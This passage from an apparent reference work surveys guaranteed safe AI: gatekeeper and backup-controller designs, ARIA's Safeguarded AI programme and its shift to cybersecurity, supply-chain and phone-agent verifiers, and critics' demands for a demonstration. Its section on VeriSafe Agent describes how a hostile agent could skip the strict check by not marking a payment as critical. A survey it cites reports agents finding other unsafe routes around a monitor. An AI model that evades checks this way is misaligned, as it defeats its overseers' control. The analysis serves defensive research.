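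Statistical certificates are more informative than an ordinary test score, but they offer much weaker protection than a sound bound. Testing 3,000 random prompts without a failure supports only an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, by the rule of thumb in the previous section. An attacker also will not choose prompts at random from the researchers' distribution. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announced a talk by Singh that presented both kinds of work as formal verification for frontier AI, so a result described that way may provide either kind of guarantee.

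### Leaving the large model unverified

Companies generally do not publish the size of their best models, but some open models give an idea of how much further verification has to scale. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the July 2026 competition, and at least 250 million times as many as the neural certificates for control systems. The largest model tested with BEAVER is much closer in size, with 70 billion parameters, but each of BEAVER's sound bounds covers only one prompt.

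The framework does not require closing this gap, because a small, trusted checker can accept or reject whatever plan, program or certificate a large model proposes, as with mathematical proofs. Checking x/100 for the random walk would take only 99 short calculations, one for each position between 0 and 100, even if a model with a trillion parameters had suggested it. Ammann suggests the same division of labor for power grids.

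This works well when there is time to check each proposal before acting on it. A controller that reacts within milliseconds has to be verified in advance. The large model could therefore design a small controller, which engineers would install only after formally verifying it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests replacing neural networks with ordinary verified software. AI could write that software directly, or researchers could extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into readable code.

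A small controller may not perform as well as the large model. That may be acceptable for charging a battery, where a simple rule can handle most of the task, but much less so for driving through a busy city, where the difficult part is recognizing what the cameras show. For tasks like driving, a small verified controller is more useful as the kind of backup described in the first section.

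## Systems that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier

Engineers combined a world model, a specification and a verifier long before modern AI, for example on the driverless Line 14 in Paris. Guaranteed safe AI requires the same combination for an AI that is more capable than its verifier. In 2024 this was a design without a working example. By the end of 2025 British teams had studied how it might apply to supply chains and power grids, and researchers in South Korea had built a verifier for AI agents that operate phones. In 2026 AI wrote proofs for real cryptographic software, where the world model consists of little more than the rules of a programming language. Outside software, no system in use yet combines all three components with a capable AI. Dantas and colleagues searched six research databases in May 2026 and found no system that gives language-model agents a formally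 grounded safety guarantee for a whole task.

### A proposer, a checker and a backup

ARIA's 2024 plan called the central component a "gatekeeper". A capable AI proposes an action, and the gatekeeper uses the world model to work out the consequences, then accepts or refuses the action. If the gatekeeper refuses, or if a monitor finds that observations contradict the world model, the simpler backup controller mentioned in the first section takes over control.

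Ammann describes one version, the black-box simplex architecture. Before each step, the checker only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards, rather than prove that the AI will behave safely forever.

Suppose an AI is driving a car toward a stationary obstacle at 20 meters per second, and the backup can brake at 5 meters per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 meters, or 40 meters at the current speed. The AI proposes speeding up to 22 meters per second over the next second. The car would travel 21 meters in that second and then need another 48.4 meters to stop, so the checker accepts only if the obstacle is at least 69.4 meters away. It would accept at 75 meters, but at 60 meters it would refuse, and the backup would stop the car with 20 meters to spare. If the car can stop safely at the start, this check keeps it able to stop safely after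 every later step, whatever the AI proposes.

The backup also relies on the world model. On ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 3 meters per second squared, and stopping from 20 meters per second would take about 67 meters. If the monitor first detects the ice 60 meters from the obstacle, the backup takes over too late to stop. Engineers therefore have to include ice in the model from the start or make sure the monitor detects it early enough.

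Under Ammann's May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a single system. The programme has not yet reported building such a system for a physical process.

### ARIA's first-phase projects

According to Ammann's programme page, the success of ARIA's programme would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on ten teams in a first phase and £8.4 million on a second.

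The first phase was mainly preparation. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, teams would find out what customers needed and write simplified specifications for concrete uses. The rest of the programme would use these specifications as benchmarks for its AI systems.

Nine teams took part. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the plans of two of them. One of these, SAGEflex, concerns the British power grid, which will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device learns to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees, according to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. The team set out to write safety specifications,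 a graded series of test problems, and software for designing and comparing controllers. These would show which controllers do well on the tests, but a guarantee would also need a verifier, which the announced plan does not include.

The other Oxford project deals with AI that runs business processes, and its plan does include a verifier, PRISM, an established program that takes a probabilistic model and calculates how likely the modeled system is to reach a given state. In a simple invented example, 2% of a company's invoices are fraudulent, an AI approves 10% of those, and a human reviewer misses 5% of the ones the AI approves. The chance that a given invoice is fraudulent and gets paid is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. PRISM can do such calculations for processes with loops and many more states. But the answer is right only if the reviewer still catches 95% of the frauds that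 the AI approves after months of working with an AI that is nearly always correct. The team planned to apply its methods with industrial partners.

In 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase and turned to cybersecurity, because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. According to Ammann's programme page, the first-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams. In the cancelled phase, a physical application was supposed to go from a specification to a working product.

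### SAILS and the pharmaceutical supply chain

ARIA features the SAILS project (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) on its programme page. The startup HASH leads it with Oxford's computer science department, according to HASH's 2025 announcement, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that in the first year the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 drug companies. The team built a library of supply-chain processes and translated them into mathematical models. It also generated synthetic data so that it could develop prototypes without companies' confidential records.

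One of the six uses in the report is keeping medicines cold. Many vaccines must stay between 2 and 8°C, and a reading outside the range triggers an investigation or the loss of the batch. HASH cites an estimate that such temperature failures cost the global drug industry more than $35 billion a year. In a post on a research notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive sets out the problem for a delayed shipment that is slowly warming:

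- The world model tracks the batch's location, temperature history and remaining shelf life, along with the weather forecast, the range of likely journey times and the available replacement stock.
- The AI can let the shipment continue, pause it in cold storage, change its route or send replacement stock.
- Its objective is to reduce waste, delay, cost and the risk of shortages.
- The safety specification forbids delivering a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment. It also forbids any action that makes a temperature failure more likely, or that takes stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower-priority one.

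The first prohibition is easy to enforce if the records are accurate, because a gate can block any batch that lacks a completed assessment. The rule against raising the risk of a temperature failure is much harder to enforce, because it requires a sound model of weather, traffic and insulation, as well as a baseline. If the truck's refrigeration is breaking down, every available action may carry more risk than the shipment faced an hour ago, so the rule must compare each action with a default, such as continuing as planned.

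HASH builds its models as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might be a batch of vaccine, and the places might be a truck, a warehouse and quarantine. Suppose a cold store has three slots, modeled with two places called "free slots" and "in store". Whenever a batch enters, one token leaves "free slots" and one appears in "in store", and the reverse happens when a batch leaves. The token counts in the two places always add up to three, so the store can never hold a fourth batch, whatever order of deliveries an AI chooses. Proofs like this are simple because they involve only counting. HASH uses extended Petri nets in which each token also carries quantities that change continuously and at random, such as temperature. These models are much more realistic, but proofs about them need the kind of probability bounds described in the previous section.

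HASH's open-source library for these models, Petrinaut, now powers modeling and optimization on the company's platform. This is progress on the world model, but neither publication reports a certified controller or a proven error bound. Parts of the report also treat simulation as if it could provide the guarantee, although simulation is a form of testing no matter how many scenarios it covers. For example, HASH proposes to test decisions about factory investments over five to ten years under many thousands of scenarios.

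A lack of usable data was the most consistent obstacle to adoption in the interviews, which suggest that mathematics is not the main cause of delay. Some factory machines store their records only locally, and suppliers may be unwilling to share theirs. Much of what a specification would have to contain is known only to planners, including when they are prepared to bend a rule. Some companies are working toward highly autonomous supply chains, but people in many interviews did not want full automation soon. Users often repeated an AI's analysis by hand because they could not trace its reasoning, and a checkable certificate might make this unnecessary. HASH expects companies to begin with tools that monitor and predict, then let AI recommend actions for people to approve, and automate decisions last.

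The report announced pilots with multinational companies for 2026. In November, ARIA's programme page described the team as working with industrial partners to build and test solutions. SAILS is therefore best described as models and requirements for a future demonstrator, and has not yet reached grade 3.

### Checking a phone agent's actions

A phone is a much smaller world than a supply chain, and its software is easier to describe. An AI agent that uses one can still do lasting damage by sending a message or making a payment. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, present VeriSafe Agent, which checks an agent's taps before they take effect. It works as follows:

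1. An app's developers list the facts that matter, such as which restaurant and time the user has selected, and describe how each button changes them. This takes five to ten lines of code per group of facts.
2. GPT-4o translates the user's instruction into logical rules about those facts. A program checks the syntax, and a separate language model translates the rules back into English for comparison with the instruction.
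3. When the agent tries to press a button, code inside the app calculates what the press would change.
4. An ordinary program evaluates the rules. It blocks a critical action unless all the conditions hold, and tells the agent which ones do not.

The main example is an instruction to reserve restaurant R before 7 p.m. and to do nothing if it is unavailable. It becomes three rules:

name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, available → reserve

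reserve, reservation succeeded → done

name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, not available → done

If the agent has selected restaurant S, the first rule's conditions fail and the reservation does not go through. The third rule is arguably too weak, because an agent that tries 6 p.m. and finds the restaurant full has met the rule's conditions and can stop, even if there is a free table at 5 p.m.

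Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 popular apps. Half of the instructions matched a recorded sequence of actions, and in the other half the researchers had changed a detail so that the actions were wrong. The best version judged 98.3% correctly, which works out to four false alarms and one missed error. It used a stored list of relevant facts for each instruction. Without the list, accuracy was 94.3%.

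The feedback also helped the agent complete tasks. On 25 difficult tasks averaging about 19 steps, the agent succeeded at 10 by itself and at 23 with the best version of VeriSafe Agent. Having a language model review each action did not help the agent complete any of the tasks it had failed. VeriSafe Agent is also cheaper than such a reviewer on long tasks, because it uses language models to write the rules, not to check every action.

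These are benchmark results (grade 1), although the apps were real. One missed error in 150 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The errors were altered instructions, not attempts to deceive the checker. The researchers had to describe the apps' screens by hand because they did not have the source code. Developers who describe their apps too coarsely would leave loopholes.

VeriSafe Agent has a more serious weakness as a safeguard against an untrustworthy AI. The agent being checked marks which of its own actions are critical. If it fails to mark a payment, the checker only gives a warning, and the payment goes through if the agent tries again. The system can catch an honest agent's mistakes, but a hostile agent could avoid the strict check by leaving out the mark. A safer design would let the app's developers decide which buttons are critical. The checker also uses a neural network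 to compare names by approximate meaning, so even the final check is not purely logical.

### Why blocking unsafe actions is not enough

VeriSafe Agent uses runtime monitoring, which Dantas and colleagues judge the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But the guarantees in the 38 studies they reviewed cover only single actions or short sequences, and an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For instance, a rule that limits each refund to $100 does not stop an agent from issuing three $90 refunds to the same customer.

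The survey describes a study of agents that handle customers' transactions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes to the same goal. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". If each unsafe attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

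This seems to contradict the phone experiments, in which blocking actions more than doubled the number of completed tasks. The specifications may explain the difference. VeriSafe Agent's rules describe what the user wants as well as what to prevent, so a refusal also directs the agent toward the goal, whereas a list of prohibitions only rules actions out. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and the verifier tax rests on a single unreplicated study. Both results are reasons to measure safety and success together, since an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

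### Which components are missing

The systems fall short in different ways:

| System | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | Process models without proven error bounds | Requirements in prose for six uses | Planned |
| SAGEflex (plan) | Grid test problems | To be written by the team | Not among the announced outputs |
| Oxford business-process project (plan) | Probabilistic process models | Safety benchmarks | PRISM |
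| VeriSafe Agent | Handwritten description of each app | Written by GPT-4o, without human audit | Checks single actions, with no bound on the overall risk |
| *Containment Verification* | Software around the AI, but not the effects of permitted actions | Rules for that software | Proof in Dafny |

VeriSafe Agent comes closest to having a world model, a specification and a verifier, at least for honest agents, but it does not offer a quantitative guarantee. *Containment Verification*, described in the first section, has the strongest proof. Combining the two might be a sensible next step for software agents, but it would not help with a power grid, which lacks a trustworthy model.

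The position paper's examples show the same divide. Its two software examples have partial results at grade 2, but none of the other six has a comparable system, even though AI can now do much more of the modeling and proving than in 2024. The most ambitious example is stabilizing the climate, and the nearest current goal is far more modest. Ammann's plan lists climate modeling as an area where the programme seeks models that people can audit, and where verification may have to check that a model is consistent rather than that it is correct. The plan does not propose to certify an AI that acts on the climate.

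### The call for a demonstration

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the position paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, but calls the agenda "vaporware", a term for software that is announced but never delivered. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal methods as an addition to current practice but does not believe that useful, sound models of complicated systems are feasible. More papers would not settle the matter. Hatfield-Dodds has bet against the agenda but would be glad to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing the bet.

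Some critics complain that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when questioned about feasibility, but cite the dangers of general-purpose AI when arguing for the agenda's importance. Another critic asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only for tasks with verifiable solutions.

Ammann replies that the approach does not have to solve every problem to deserve serious investment. It targets AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not so advanced that it can discover new physics. Each application may be narrow, but the same method could produce many of them. Securing software and infrastructure would also limit the damage that any rogue AI could do, including an unverified one. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, because narrow guarantees can reduce a general danger, but it leaves the demand for a demonstration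 unmet.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, as in the icy road example, and a monitor tests that assumption.

As of December 2026, the challenge remains unanswered for physical systems. AI has written proofs of cryptographic code, so "vaporware" no longer describes the software half of the agenda, but Hatfield-Dodds's doubts were mainly about modeling the rest of the world. A convincing answer would be a controller designed by a capable AI that runs on a company's real data, with a world model audited by outside experts and a risk bound low enough to be useful. The SAILS pilots could produce such a controller, as could a new round of applications that ARIA may fund in 2027.

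Developers release frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without such guarantees. ARIA had hoped that successful demonstrations would help build international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely, and the programme has made it a priority to help society withstand AI that no gatekeeper controls.

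## Funded programmes and research teams

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public body that the British Parliament created to fund ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. In 2024 ARIA planned to build gatekeepers for powerful AI and test them on physical systems such as power grids. It dropped the programme's largest award in late 2025, and in 2026 it moved its applied work to cybersecurity.

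### Three areas and their budgets

The programme began with three technical areas. "Scaffolding" would produce a language for world models and specifications, software to store and check them, and tools for the people who write and review them. "Machine learning" would adapt frontier AI to do much of the modelling and proving. "Applications" would try the results on real problems.

Designing the language is mostly a job for mathematicians. Ammann's programme pages list 22 theory projects, 7 of which had closed by August 2026. Together the projects are supposed to produce one definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. The individual grants are small. The University of Oxford reports £682,000 for work on probability in category theory, £234,000 for a project on certifying AI agents and £85,000 for one on communication protocols. Turning the theory into software costs more.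 Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, offered £14.2 million to three to six teams of developers.

ARIA (2024) set aside another £3.4 million for social and legal questions. For example, someone has to decide how much risk a guarantee should tolerate, and people who disagree about this may have to share one specification. Ammann's programme chose six teams. One studies how to combine people's differing preferences fairly, and another works on checking an AI system's safety without exposing private data.

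| Work | Sum offered | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million for the first year | 22 projects | Ammann |
| Software platform and interfaces | £14.2 million | Three to six teams planned | Innovate UK Business Connect |
| Social and legal questions | £3.4 million | Six teams | ARIA |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1 million | A handful of teams developed proposals | Ammann |
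| Machine learning, main award | £18 million | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling | Ammann |
| Physical applications, first phase | £5.4 million | Nine teams | ARIA |
| Physical applications, second phase | £8.4 million | Cancelled | ARIA |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | Eight projects by October 2026 | Ammann |

These are the sums ARIA offered, not what it paid. Even without the cancelled £8.4 million, they add up to £65.5 million, which is more than the programme's budget. ARIA must therefore have paid out less than it offered in some calls, or some of the money is counted twice.

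### The £18 million award

The machine-learning award would have used almost a third of the budget. In the April 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple and Ammann's team said they wanted to challenge a common objection to the framework: even if someone could specify safety in the real world, training an AI to provably meet the specification would cost too much to compete commercially. The winning organization would start from an existing frontier model and adapt it for four tasks:

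1. Help experts write world models and specifications.
2. Draw reliable conclusions from those models.
3. Prove that a proposed action or plan is safe, or bound its risk.
4. Train controllers that perform well and have a safe backup.

In this arrangement, the most capable AI would stay in a secure "box", where it would design controllers and supply proofs about them. Only the checked controllers would leave the box.

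Because such an AI could do serious harm in the wrong hands, ARIA cared as much about the organization doing the research as about the research itself. In their June 2025 call, Dalrymple and Ammann's team asked for a British nonprofit with excellent security and a board whose only duty was to the public interest. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate nonprofit. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

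ARIA did not choose a winner. In an interview that ARIA published on November 28, 2025, Dalrymple recalls telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would probably reject every applicant. The technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple says this happened shortly before applications closed. Applications were due on October 1, so ARIA made the decision around September unless it had moved the deadline.

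Dalrymple's reason was that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend.

In May 2026, Yao's rerun of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks showed that this forecast was right about proofs. The nonprofit would have started at the beginning of 2026, so general-purpose models would have overtaken much of its work on proofs within months.

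### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications. It had planned to pick two to four areas by July 2026 and have the teams deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of selling powerful AI. A grid operator, for example, would buy a narrow controller with a guarantee instead of using a frontier model directly. This would reduce the danger only if developers kept their riskiest models off the open market. According to Ammann's programme page, the hypothesis that they might do so has now been falsified.

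ARIA's other reason is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, as Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis. The original plan depended on such an agreement because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it.

Dalrymple moved to a technical advisor role during this period, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. ARIA's new chief executive was Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS program on verified vehicle software. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

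### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann's thesis reduces the programme to two areas, tooling and applications, and moves the £18 million to tooling. The tooling includes the modeling language described earlier and a new kind of platform for storing proofs.

Proof assistants keep proofs in text files that suit human authors. ARIA wants a database of definitions, models and proofs that many AI agents can edit at once. The database would accept a theorem only with a proof that passes checking, and agents could add a fact without rechecking everything else. De Moura is concerned that current checking methods will not scale to billion-line libraries, which is a good argument for building such a database.

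As AI takes over proof writing, people mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore wants interfaces that point reviewers to hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. A regulator also needs evidence that a proof applies to the version of the system a company is running. That evidence is hard to provide when the company will not reveal its code, but the thesis names cryptographic methods that could help.

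The cancelled award disrupted this plan, because the nonprofit was supposed to take over the toolkit's code in 2027 and maintain it. Ammann now lists finding someone to maintain the software among the programme's open problems. In autumn 2026, ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit.

### The verified firewall and the cybersecurity call

In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as the first real test of the toolkit. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send their signals over dedicated wires, but many of these signals now cross the internet, where attackers can reach them.

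Suppose a firewall protects a pumping station, and the specification says that no command may reach the pumps unless the control room sent it. The world model can let the attacker send any bits at any time, which is a sound overapproximation because nothing else can arrive over a network. Engineers would then prove that the firewall rejects every message without a valid digital signature. The guarantee would depend on nobody forging a signature or stealing the control room's key. It would also not protect against a criminal who tricked an operator into sending a harmful command.

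Cybersecurity suits the framework so well because a very simple world model can cover every possible network attack. Ammann's team makes a similar argument in the cybersecurity call of May 2026, but limits it to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a system. The team estimates that such attacks cause 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. The rest comes from attacks that use methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers.

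According to the call, a robust solution would be worth a trillion pounds a year or more. That figure is better read as a ceiling, because reaching it would mean preventing nearly all the damage from these attacks. For that, verified software would have to replace vulnerable software almost everywhere.

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a SoTA Letters piece inviting applications, Ammann explains why finding and fixing bugs with AI is not enough. Attackers and defenders benefit about equally from better bug-finding tools, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems that cannot easily stop running. A proof can instead rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Ammann acknowledges that writing the right specification for a real system remains hard.

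The plans had by then grown well beyond firewalls. Possible targets included operating systems, browsers, compilers, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and £2 million to £3 million to one independent "red team", which attacks it. They work in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
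2. For one week, the red team tries to break it, having watched the whole development process.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the attacks and agrees on a harder target with ARIA.

The red team's job is to find bugs the proofs don't cover, like those in lean-zip's archive reader and in Lean's runtime. ARIA also wants proofs to extend to compiled programs and eventually to hardware, since attackers will look for weaknesses below whatever layer has a proof.

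The budget shows that ARIA expects AI to do much of the work. A typical team has two to four people and can spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost £1.6 million, about half of a £3 million award.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, according to Ammann's programme page. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Even at the lowest sums in the call, eight awards would use nearly all of the £20 million. Yet ARIA's *Funding* still lists the call as open, which suggests some awards are smaller or ARIA has found more money. Innovate UK Business Connect gave October 31 as the deadline for the next round.

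The first cycle would have ended in late October for teams that started on time. ARIA's pages from that autumn describe the projects' aims but list no finished components or red-team results, so the projects have no grade yet on this reference's scale. A verified component that survives an attack in a realistic setting would count as a demonstrator (grade 3).

### Did the money follow the need, or did the aim change?

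One interpretation of these decisions is that AI learned to write proofs sooner than expected, so ARIA moved its money to things that were still scarce. The cancelled £18 million award fits this interpretation well. The funded tooling includes a language for world models, a platform for very large proofs and help for people who review specifications. It was not obvious that AI companies would provide any of these.

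But only two of the award's four tasks were mainly about reasoning and proof. The other two were writing world models and training safe controllers, where general-purpose models have made much less progress. If scarcity had been ARIA's only criterion, it would also have had good reason to keep the physical applications, because they would have tested world models, the component that was furthest behind. Cybersecurity, by contrast, needs the simplest world models.

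The other interpretation is that ARIA gave up on guarding powerful AI and turned to protecting software from it. The change in how the programme describes its goal supports this. In April 2025, the goal on Ammann's programme page was to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The current page describes fleets of AI agents that verify critical systems, and its statement of the goal no longer mentions a gatekeeper.

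The programme also relies more on AI behaving well. The original design isolated the most capable AI because it might be dangerous, whereas the new plan uses frontier models as everyday tools. Ammann asks in the thesis whether they will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The proof checker guards against false proofs even if the models are untrustworthy, but agents that help people write specifications could mislead them in ways no checker would detect.

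The programme has not abandoned its original aim, however. The theory teams are still working on models of physical systems and on certificates for neural controllers. The thesis still includes controllers with monitors and backups, and one goal of the cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents. Ammann also raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, but the programme ends that December, so any teams it funded would have a year at most.

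Faster progress in AI is a convincing reason for cancelling the £18 million award. But cancelling the physical applications was a change of aim, at least for the applied work, and ARIA comes close to saying so in its own explanation. The change is defensible, since secure software limits the harm from any AI, but the programme is no longer on course to answer the critics who doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough.

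### Other organizations

Among the other organizations, LawZero comes closest to pursuing the whole framework, because its Scientist AI proposal covers both knowledge of the world and a safeguard against specified harms. But the guarantee would depend on estimated probabilities rather than a proof about each action.

Most other groups work on one component. Atlas Computing, a research nonprofit founded by Evan Miyazono, builds prototype AI tools for writing formal specifications. In 2025 it published a design for a set of tools for specifying, writing and verifying code. The Beneficial AI Foundation supports the whole framework, but its best-known technical output is the vericoding benchmark, a software project that its researchers led.

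A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, could also help. According to ARIA, it has £49.8 million, nearly as much as Safeguarded AI, to help AI agents deal securely with one another when they have no reason to trust each other. Part of the money is for research that would base security on provable guarantees instead of testing.

DARPA has contributed verified software rather than guarantees for AI. Its HACMS program, which ran from 2012 to 2017, is still the example ARIA cites most often when it argues that verified systems can resist real attackers. TRACTOR, a DARPA program for translating C to Rust, could supply safer code for the same kinds of systems.

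Companies such as Math, Inc., Asymptotic, Anthropic and OpenAI now produce many of the strongest AI-written proofs. Their work makes verification easier, but it does not provide world models of physical systems.

A small community pursues the framework as a whole. In March 2025 the Beneficial AI Foundation sponsored the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, a two-day meeting of researchers, funders and industry experts in San Francisco. Seven of the nine listed speakers had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as had two of the three organizers, Ammann and Goldhaber (the third was Miyazono). A seminar series on guaranteed safe AI was still running in May 2026. ARIA's grants have drawn in a wider group, including specialists in category theory, programming languages, law and supply chains, many of whom had not worked on AI safety before.
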